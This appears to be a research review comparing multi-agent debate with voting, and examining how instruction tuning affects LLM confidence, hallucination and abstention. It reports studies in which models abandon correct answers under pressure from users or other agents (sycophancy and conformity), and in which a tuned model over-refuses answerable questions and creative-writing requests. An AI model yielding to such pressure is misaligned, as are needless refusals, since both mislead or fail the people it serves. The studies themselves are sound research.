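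Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of 30 news articles. The number of words the summaries shared with reference summaries changed little over three rounds. But a summary can share most of its words with a reference and still contain a false statement. The voting explanation is therefore well supported for short answers, but no one has properly tested it on the false statements in long ones.

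### One agent that thinks for longer

A fixed budget can also go to a single agent that reasons for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens. Across 96 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted from their work, the multi-agent systems were 0.7 points behind on average. But half of these comparisons used a "sequential" system that refines one answer in a single context, with no exchange between separate agents. Without those comparisons, the multi-agent systems were 0.2 points ahead, which is effectively a tie.

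Nguyen and colleagues reached a different result with two small models. Debate beat a single agent by 0.2 and 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro, and by 4.9 and 9.9 points on school mathematics. The single agents could write up to 8,192 tokens but stopped after about 275 on mathematics and 540 on MMLU-Pro. For models like these, making several attempts is a better use of extra computation than allowing a longer answer. Voting gave the same benefit without any exchange between agents. A model trained to reason at length might make better use of the token limit.

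Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use tools and, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, found that the benefit of adding agents levels off once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In 18 of their comparisons on software and command-line tasks, centrally coordinated teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than one agent with the same maximum number of steps. These tasks involve running programs and dividing up a job, so the results are weak evidence about recalling facts.

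Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's wider audit covers nine published studies. Five of them compared multi-agent systems both with one answer from a single agent and with several sampled answers. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it had no lead over the sampled answers. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems trailed by an average of 4.2 points. That average can't be applied to multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The 53 comparisons in which the lead disappeared are better evidence, because only the baseline changed.

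### How an exchange could still beat a vote

Agents that know different things can share useful information, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer. The proof applies to an ideal reasoner, though, and a real model might use its evidence better after reading another agent's attempt.

To test the opposite case, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-way choice among five agents. The evidence they all shared pointed to a wrong option, so they had to combine their private evidence to find the right one. Agents that debated were right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote using nearly the same number of tokens. Both results were below the 25% expected from random guessing, and agents that read messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%. One agent with all the evidence scored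 92.5%, so the evidence was sufficient, but this small model failed to combine it through debate.

Mixing models can also bring in different knowledge, or at least different errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who attribute the weakness of ordinary debate to a loss of variety among the candidate answers. But variety also improves voting, so the fair comparison is with a vote among the same mixed models. Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison for 80 teams of three models, and voting scored one point higher overall and tied with debate on MMLU. Debate was significantly ahead in one of 20 comparisons across team types and tests, by 2.8 points on MMLU, but one such result in 20 could easily be chance.

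Debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions when Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist. Debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

If agents are more confident when they are right, right answers could have more influence. Suppose that, in the earlier example with tallies of 6 and 4, each right answer adds 1.5 to its tally and each wrong one adds 1. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 in one round, so the martingale result no longer holds.

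This works only if agents are more confident when they are right. By the last round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's MMLU-Hard debates, Qwen's agents reported 95% confidence on average, and were only 1.4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Weighting answers by those numbers would raise the belief in the example to about 0.601. When agents revised alone, the gap was 4.2 points, which is still small. A better measure of confidence could change this result, but it would also allow a weighted vote without any exchange between agents.

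Choi and colleagues tested two debate rules that treat the majority answer as correct. In one, agents that agree with the majority keep their answers. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average score after two rounds of debate by about three points, to 76.3%, below the 76.9% for plain voting. Most of the gain was in arithmetic. On medicine, after five rounds, the rules scored 80.9% and 79.8%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary debate.

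Better selection of the final answer might also help, because often at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted. But in the one test that allows a comparison, a perfect selector would find the right answer more often among agents that revised alone than among agents that debated. On GSM-Hard, at least one of ten Qwen agents had the right answer to 64.5% of the questions after debate and 70.3% after revising alone. The two other models showed the same pattern.

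A system could instead use debate only on the questions where it helps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a two-agent debate with a vote on three answers, allowing each method up to 960 generated tokens. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require linking several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7% with debate and 40.3% with voting, while Ministral scored 47.0% with debate and 49.0% with voting. On school mathematics, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting.

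Debate and voting had equal nominal budgets, but the median debate on MuSiQue used more than 400 tokens, while the median vote used between 26 and 117. Llama's gain of ten questions may therefore come from generating more text.

All of the net gain came from the 74 questions on which the three votes all differed. On these, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. When the votes were unanimous, it corrected 17 and made 18 wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore tried using debate only when all three votes differed. Accuracy rose to 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method, though neither gain was statistically significant.

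This rule requires debate on only a quarter to a third of the questions, but it misses every error on which the votes agree. Hu and colleagues state that such unanimous errors make up 66% of the cases where debate helps. Their counts for Llama give 17 out of 47, or 36%, and reach 66% only if two-to-one votes are included. Even at 36%, debate can correct some errors that no vote would catch, but these agents also changed just as many right answers to wrong ones.

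## Does tuning change what a model knows or how readily it answers?

Voting and debate can only use the answers a model gives. Tuning may change how readily the model answers without changing what it knows. One sign of this would be an increase in the model's confidence without an increase in its accuracy.

### Confidence before and after tuning

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruct versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one option over the others, and by asking the model how likely its chosen answer was to be right.

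Both kinds of confidence rose in all nine comparisons. Accuracy rose significantly in four, fell significantly in one and changed by a point or less in the rest. On ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B both got 82.2% of the questions right, but average stated confidence was 49.2% for the base version and 90.4% for the instruct version.

The models' probabilities became less well calibrated in every comparison. Mistral 7B's accuracy on MMLU stayed just below 60%, while its expected calibration error rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points. But the calibration error for stated confidence fell in six of the nine comparisons. Llama's error on ARC-Easy fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points because the base version's stated confidence had been far below its accuracy.

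Llama's averages on the three tests suggest that this improvement had little to do with the model knowing which answers were right.

| Test | Base: right | Base: stated confidence | Instruct: right | Instruct: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 49.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 75.9% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 48.2% | 68.4% | 91.8% |

The base version's average confidence was just under 50% on every test, and the instruct version's was just over 90%, regardless of difficulty. The higher confidence is closer to actual accuracy on an easy test but further from it on a hard one. On MMLU, the calibration error for stated confidence therefore rose from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

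These tests make the model choose an option, so they can't show whether it would have declined to answer. The instruct versions may also have gone through later training stages. But the Tülu 3 checkpoints suggest the same conclusion, since confident errors multiplied during instruction tuning and again afterwards.

Proskurina and colleagues also collected five explanations for each answer. In all nine comparisons, the instruct version's explanations were worded more alike than the base version's. The study measured only wording, but if the reasoning is also more alike, several answers from a tuned model would provide less independent evidence than you would expect from their number, which would weaken both voting and debate.

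### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* suggests that models remain so ready to answer after all this training because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines use this kind of grading. The other, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

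A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs *c* points, the expected score from answering is:

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, a tester sets *t* equal to that fraction and solves for the penalty:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three and 90% requires nine. (The paper gives two points for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives three.) In the earlier example, the model assigns a 40% chance to Vienna as a composer's birthplace. Under ordinary grading, it can expect 0.4 points from naming Vienna. With a one-point penalty, it can expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should abstain.

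The formula also helps in choosing between model A, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong, and model B, with 55 right and 15 wrong. Model A scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than 0.2 points, equivalent to a threshold of one in six. It is the better choice only for someone who wants an answer even when it is almost five times as likely to be wrong as right.

OpenAI's researchers propose stating the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests as well as specialised hallucination benchmarks. A well-behaved model would then answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, and testers could check whether its errors fell accordingly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame accuracy-based tests in the title of a version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

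The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how much guessing those incentives cause. The instruction-tuning loss contains no test score, so grading affects this stage only indirectly, when developers use benchmark results to choose data and checkpoints. Grading affects reinforcement learning directly if wrong answers and blank answers both earn no reward. Even then, the training doesn't always make a model guess more. Olmo 3 declined more requests for biographies after its final stage of reinforcement learning than before it.

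OpenAI's paper also argues that a base model will always make some errors, because many facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Tuning can't easily supply all those dates, but it can teach a model to leave them out. As an extreme case, the paper describes a system that would know very little but never hallucinate, because it would answer only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise say "I don't know."

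### Keeping example responses within the model's knowledge

A less drastic approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the example responses, so that tuning gives the model less practice at stating facts it hasn't learned. Developers then need a way to tell which facts the base model has learned.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the base model write some of the responses. They first separated instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For each factual instruction, they showed the base model five similar examples and replaced the human-written response with ten that the model wrote. The other instructions kept their human-written responses.

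A pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B had suggested this approach. With retrieved documents in its prompt, the base model wrote biographies that scored 55.4% on FActScore, compared with 39.1% without them. But tuning on the more accurate biographies didn't make the model more accurate. It scored 35.7%, slightly lower than the 37.9% it scored when tuned on the less accurate ones.

Lin and colleagues then tuned Llama 2 70B on general instructions and counted the correct and false facts in each biography.

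| Llama 2 70B | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| Tuned on human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Tuned with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |

The model tuned on human responses gave about six more correct facts per biography than the base model, so its lower score isn't a sign that it knew less. It wrote more, and about two thirds of what it added was false. FLAME removed seven false facts per biography but also lost about one correct fact, and a judge model rated its general responses about as highly as those of the standard version.

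Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human responses but split them into atomic claims. They estimated the base model's uncertainty about each claim from the probabilities it assigned to the words. Removing the most uncertain quarter of the claims before tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, but a judge model told to ignore truthfulness rated it less helpful.

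Their method, UNIT, therefore leaves the response intact and adds a list of the uncertain claims at the end. The tuned model learns to add such a list to its own answers. To test these warnings, Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims the model flagged and the share of true claims it did not flag. Flagging at random would score 50%, and UNIT scored between 50.5% and 54.7%, so a user would learn little from the list. Even with the best possible cut-off, their measure of uncertainty would have reached only about 62%.

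Becker and colleagues compared FLAME with a version of UNIT that deletes uncertain claims and added two methods of their own. The first, Evidence Rewrite, starts with the base model's response, as FLAME does, but removes every claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Another model then turns the remaining claims into a fluent response.

Recall Rewrite instead starts with the human response and tests the base model on each factual claim:

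1. A stronger model writes five questions about the claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice, without seeing the response.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

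To test whether a model knows that the Commodore 64 went on sale in 1982, one question might ask for the year and another for the computer that Commodore launched that year. When Becker and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen 3 4B this way, 79.4% of the factual claims counted as known.

### Fewer claims, and fewer false ones

Becker and colleagues tuned that model on different versions of the same 3,468 examples, then asked it for biographies of 500 people. The values for unsupported claims in this table are calculated from Becker and colleagues' other figures.

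| Tuning method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT (claims deleted) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2% and removed more than three quarters of the unsupported ones. It also halved the number of supported claims, and the model refused to write anything about half of the people.

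The FActScore rose far more, from 34.1 to 76.4, because refusals again count as fully supported. For the total to come out at 76.4, the 248 biographies that the model did write must have averaged about 52.4:

$$\frac{252 \times 100 + 248 \times 52.4}{500} \approx 76.4$$

Other ways of counting refusals give very different results for the same biographies.

| Treatment of refusals | Standard tuning | Recall Rewrite | Change |
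|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 34.1 | 76.4 | +42.3 |
| Left out | 33.6 | 52.4 | +18.8 |
| Zero | 33.3 | 26.0 | −7.3 |

Even the middle row may overstate the gain from Recall Rewrite. Becker and colleagues found that the standard model made things up about almost all the people Recall Rewrite refused to answer about. If the standard model averaged about 16 on those 252 people, it would already have averaged 52.4 on the other 248. The whole gain could then come from answering only about easier people.

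That explanation is less likely for WildHalu, the benchmark with more varied subjects. Recall Rewrite refused only 55 of the 500 subjects, and the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. If refusals alone explained the gain in FActScore, the standard model would have averaged about 12 on those 55 subjects, compared with 74 on all 500, even though some of the 55 were well known. Recall Rewrite therefore probably improved some of the answers themselves.

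Deleting claims with UNIT improved biographies less, but the gain is easier to interpret. The model refused to write about only three people and made almost as many supported claims as after standard tuning, while unsupported claims fell by about a third. It seems to have learned to leave out doubtful details while still answering. FLAME didn't help here. A small model's own responses contain many errors, so they may be poor training examples, whereas Lin and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters.

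Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training responses. They kept the prompts the same, and each training set had 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training examples stayed within its knowledge refused often. This is the most direct evidence so far for Schulman's argument that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know, which the experiments on forgetting did not test. Responses with half their facts unknown did as much harm as those with all of them unknown. The experiment used one small model, and the responses with more known claims were also longer.

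A model that refuses more often should ideally refuse unanswerable questions. UnknownBench contains equal numbers of ordinary and unanswerable questions. The refusal rates here are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

| Kind of unanswerable question | Standard: unanswerable refused | Standard: answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable refused | Recall Rewrite: answerable refused |
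|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
| Noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Its accuracy at telling them apart fell by about two points on the false-premise test and rose by three to four points on the other two tests. Most of the change therefore looks like a general reluctance to answer, with at best a small improvement in recognising what can't be answered. The model also refused some tasks that need no factual recall. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

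### Invented terms and risky words

A developer can also teach caution without finding out what the base model knows. In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Temizel made up terms, checked that they didn't exist, and created 31,487 example responses to questions about them. The responses teach a model to acknowledge its uncertainty instead of explaining the term. The researchers did 400 training runs on two small instruction-tuned models, pairing each run on these examples with a control run on ordinary ones.

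The main measure, from *HypoTermQA* (2024), is the share of questions about invented terms that a model answers validly. The median gain ranged from 1.36% to 26.46%. FActScore rose by only 0.52–0.61%, and MMLU accuracy fell by 0.26–0.31%.

The paired controls make these figures fairly trustworthy, but the figures suggest that the lesson doesn't carry over well to real subjects. An invented term is entirely unfamiliar. A model may have learned a minor scientist's name and field but not the birthplace, so it has to detect a missing fact about a subject that is otherwise familiar.

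Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, changed the loss instead of the examples. Their method needs a risk score for every sentence in the example responses, with higher scores for sentences that have weaker factual support. It then adds a penalty for being too confident in the factual words of risky sentences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl[-\log(1-p_t)\bigr]$$

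Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the example's token at position *t*, α is the sentence's risk, *N* is the number of factual tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At full risk and before weighting, a token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the penalty, while one with probability 0.1 adds 0.1. The penalty is meant to lower the model's confidence without pushing it towards a different answer, so it applies only if the token is the model's most probable token and would remain so at a reduced probability.

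Compared with standard tuning, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5 points for Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 0.5-point gain may be noise, because a much weaker penalty lowered the same model's average by 0.4 points. With a stronger penalty (λ of 0.5 instead of 0.1), Qwen 3 4B's average on general tests was two points lower than with standard tuning.

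All three factual tests check answers against reference text or give the model retrieved passages to answer from, so they are closer to tests of faithfulness than of recall. Because none measures whether the model became better at abstaining, PRISM's results provide little evidence of how readily the model answers from memory.

### Error rates of frontier models in 2026

The experiments so far used small or older models. For current ones, the most useful figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

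When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. The table shows the most accurate model on each of three later leaderboards. The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Leaderboard | Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
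| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Between the first and last rows, errors fell by 25 points and right answers rose by 22, so these models reduced errors mainly by getting more right, whereas Recall Rewrite did so mainly by saying less. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But most models score lower on the new version, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

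Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines like this:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57%, although it is wrong on only 12% of all questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, which Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes as the best among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Carbon is therefore wrong on at most about 2% of all questions, but it may leave up to half of them unanswered or only partly answered.

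A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, came third with 8%, and a model with about one billion parameters came first on the September leaderboard with 1%. Models of that size presumably reach such rates by declining most questions.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The post first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, but by late afternoon it listed 2%. Over the same period, the rate listed for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A difference of two or three points between developers' published rates could therefore easily come from how they measured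 them.

These scores cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because a leaderboard has no base versions or intermediate checkpoints to compare the finished models with. The scores also vary with how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, from 77% to 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Becker and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the rest of a training recipe can add. Alibaba's instruct version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but it made 6,100 supported claims compared with that model's 2,561. A larger set of instruction examples doesn't seem to be enough to match this result. When Becker and colleagues tuned the base model on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, it refused only one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were supported.

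## Do agents correct one another or merely agree?

An agent in a debate must decide whether to keep its answer after reading a different one. Du and colleagues found their agents fairly agreeable and suggested that instruction tuning or training on human feedback might be the cause. If so, instruction tuning and debate work against each other, because the training that makes a model good at answering questions would also make it worse at criticising other agents' answers.

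Du and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation. To test it, researchers would have to give base and instruction-tuned models the same wrong answer and count how often each accepts it.

### Does tuning make models give in?

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models rely more than base models on what a user tells them, and are significantly more likely to accept false information from the user. Chat formats label each message as the user's or the assistant's, and tuning shifted the models' susceptibility from the assistant's messages to the user's. This shift is a plausible side effect of training a model to act on what users write. It matters for debate between agents because a system may deliver other agents' answers inside a user message.

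A larger comparison suggests the opposite for most models. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Factual sycophancy here means giving up a correct, checkable answer under social pressure. Each question came with the right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers kept only the questions on which a model already favoured the right answer, then added a message supporting the wrong one.

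An appeal to an expert flipped 55% of the answers. A message from a "very sure" user flipped 47%, and one from a very unsure user flipped 17%. A claim that the majority favoured the wrong answer, which was the message closest to a debate, flipped 21%. Messages that mentioned the user's status or a reward without endorsing an answer flipped fewer than 1%.

Model size mattered most. The researchers' statistical model attributed about 63% of the variation it explained to size and how tuning's effect changes with size, and only about 15% to an effect of training stage that is constant across sizes. In 17 of 23 pairs, the tuned version resisted its most damaging type of message better than the base version did. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. When tuning hurt a model below 7 billion parameters, the median loss was 42 percentage points, compared with a median gain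 of 9 points when it helped.

To explain the difference, De Marez and colleagues measured how strongly a model favours the right answer:

$$S = \log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

An answer flips when a message pushes the margin *S* below zero. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%, its margin is 2.2. A push of 3 lowers the margin to −0.8 and the right answer's probability to 31%. If the margin had started at 5, the same push would have left the right answer at 88%.

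On questions that both versions of a model got right, messages flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the tuned models' answers. The tuned models started with much larger margins, but relative to the spread of their own margins, they moved about as far as the base models did. Their extra resistance therefore came from the higher confidence that tuning produces, and there was no sign that they were better at judging which claims to believe.

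The same confidence probably also makes models keep wrong answers, but this test excluded wrong answers. A model that resists a user's false claim may resist another agent's correction just as firmly. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to sway.

These results cover facts that a model already favours over one alternative, so tuned models could still accept more false claims about unfamiliar subjects. They also compare base models with finished releases, so part of the problem may come from a later stage, such as the preference training that made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

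### Pressure from other models

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to pressure from other agents. They used 400 humanities questions from MMLU to which the model gave the right answer a probability above 80%, then had three other models argue for the same wrong answer.

| How the wrong answer reached the model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
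| One user insisted on it | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed arguments | 35.8% |
| Three named models' arguments, plus a line stating that all three agree | 75.8% |
| The same, with deliberately weak arguments | 30.3% |
| The strong arguments and closing line, labelled as the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% |

Adding the statement of agreement to the unnamed arguments raised the share from 35.8% to 81.0%, and naming the models did not increase it further. The model therefore responded more to unanimity than to which models were arguing. Argument quality mattered when the arguments appeared in a user message, but even deliberately weak arguments succeeded 93% of the time when the format labelled them as the model's own words.

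Kumarappan and Mujoo also traced where the change happens inside the model. They ran each question with and without the arguments, then copied internal states from the run without arguments into the run with them. Copying the state at layer 18 or later of the model's 32 layers restored 96% of the lost probability of the right answer. Other tests suggested that the pressure suppresses the features behind the model's ordinary reasoning, and the researchers found no separate mechanism for agreeing.

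In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, base models abandoned at least as many right answers as their instruct versions. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that later training partly reduces the problem. This may overstate the benefit of tuning, because the main test ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (". After a passage in which three sources name option A, "A" is a natural continuation for a base model. The comparison is better evidence that a model can adopt other agents' errors without any tuning, so Du and colleagues' suggestion is at best an incomplete explanation.

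### Corrected and abandoned answers

The tests by De Marez and colleagues and by Kumarappan and Mujoo count only the right answers that a model gives up. A model that ignored every message would get a perfect score but contribute nothing to a debate beyond its first answer. Judging a debate requires counting both the wrong answers that agents correct and the right answers that they abandon.

Suppose an agent starts with a share *p* of its answers right. If it corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *a* of its right ones, its new accuracy is:

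$$p' = p + c(1-p) - ap$$

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 questions right before a debate. If the debate leads it to correct 40% of its wrong answers (8 of 20) and abandon only 15% of its right ones (12 of 80), its accuracy still falls from 80% to 76%.

Accuracy rises only when:

$$p < \frac{c}{c+a}$$

With these rates, debate helps an agent only if it starts below about 73% accuracy. An agent that starts at 50% would rise to 62.5%. To benefit from debate, a more accurate model has to be more selective about changing its answers.

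Counting how many agents correct a wrong answer and how many abandon a right one can mislead when the group ends with a vote. If two of three agents already agree, the third can join them by correcting its answer or abandoning a right one, and the result of the vote stays the same. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, use the term "blind conformity" for agents in the minority dropping their own reasoning to match the majority. This wastes the minority's knowledge, but it can't by itself turn a right majority into a wrong one. The vote gets worse only if agents in right majorities switch to a wrong answer, or if groups with no majority settle on one.

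### What happened in actual debates

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that votes often got worse after debate. They built ten three-agent teams from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each test used 100 questions and five repeated runs. The table shows the change in percentage points for half of the teams.

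| Team | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

After debate, the vote was less accurate in 21 of 30 cases across the ten teams. Accuracy fell for every team on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but rose for six on mathematics. This fits the idea that agents correct one another more easily when they can check the steps. Many of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs, although the fall for all ten teams on common-sense questions is unlikely to be chance. Three Mistral agents scored 24.4% on MMLU after debate, about what random guessing would give, so unreadable answers may account for some of their drop.

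When Wynn and colleagues counted the changes by individual agents, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In Ferreira and colleagues' 23-model study, corrections were more common. So the balance between corrections and new errors in a debate can change with the models, the questions and the format.

In Wynn and colleagues' debates, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Switching can be reasonable in that position. If three agents answer a two-option question independently and each is right 70% of the time, a pair that outvotes the third is also right 70% of the time, so the third should usually switch. But an agent that switches whenever it is outvoted adds nothing to a vote.

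Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. Simple sycophancy is therefore unlikely to be the explanation, or if it is, a prompt can't easily remove it.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a controlled study using logic puzzles, reports more favourable results. Agents had to work out which players in a story always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. They discussed one player at a time, explained whom they agreed with and revised their solutions. The table shows the share of puzzles with every role identified correctly.

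| Players in the puzzle | Average agent: before | Average agent: after | Group: before | Group: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

Corrections clearly outnumbered abandoned correct answers here, and the final group decision was far better than a vote on the first solutions. But most teams mixed strong and weak models, so two weak agents could outvote a strong one at the start and then learn from its reasoning. The paper concludes that the strongest agent limits what a team can achieve, so using that agent alone might have worked as well. When the agents had no majority on a role, a separate supervisor model such as GPT-5 could decide. This may have raised the group's final score but not the average agent's.

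Agents that began in a right majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If each model abandoned 3% of its right answers, debate would raise accuracy only when starting accuracy was below about 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% for Flash-Lite. These figures leave out agents that began in the minority, but they show how much a debate can depend on the models' ability to recognise a sound argument.

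Wu, Li and Li also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the agents' reasoning. Agents that followed well-rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of the others were right less than 55% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the value of good reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 received the correct solution with each argument and may have rated arguments higher when their conclusions were right.

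### When the user is wrong

A group of agents can also adopt a user's error. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), a user endorsed a wrong answer to each of 250 MMLU questions. Six tuned Qwen and Llama models first judged the user's answer independently, then saw one another's verdicts and could change their own. Accuracy fell over the rounds, so the agents changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The smaller Llama models, which were among the less reliable, had a relatively strong influence on the others.

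The agents exchanged only one word each, "correct" or "incorrect", and gave no reasons, so an agent that saw several others accept the claim could check only the number of votes. This is a harsher test than a debate with full arguments, and it measures deference to a user's claim as it spreads through a group, not deference to the agents themselves.

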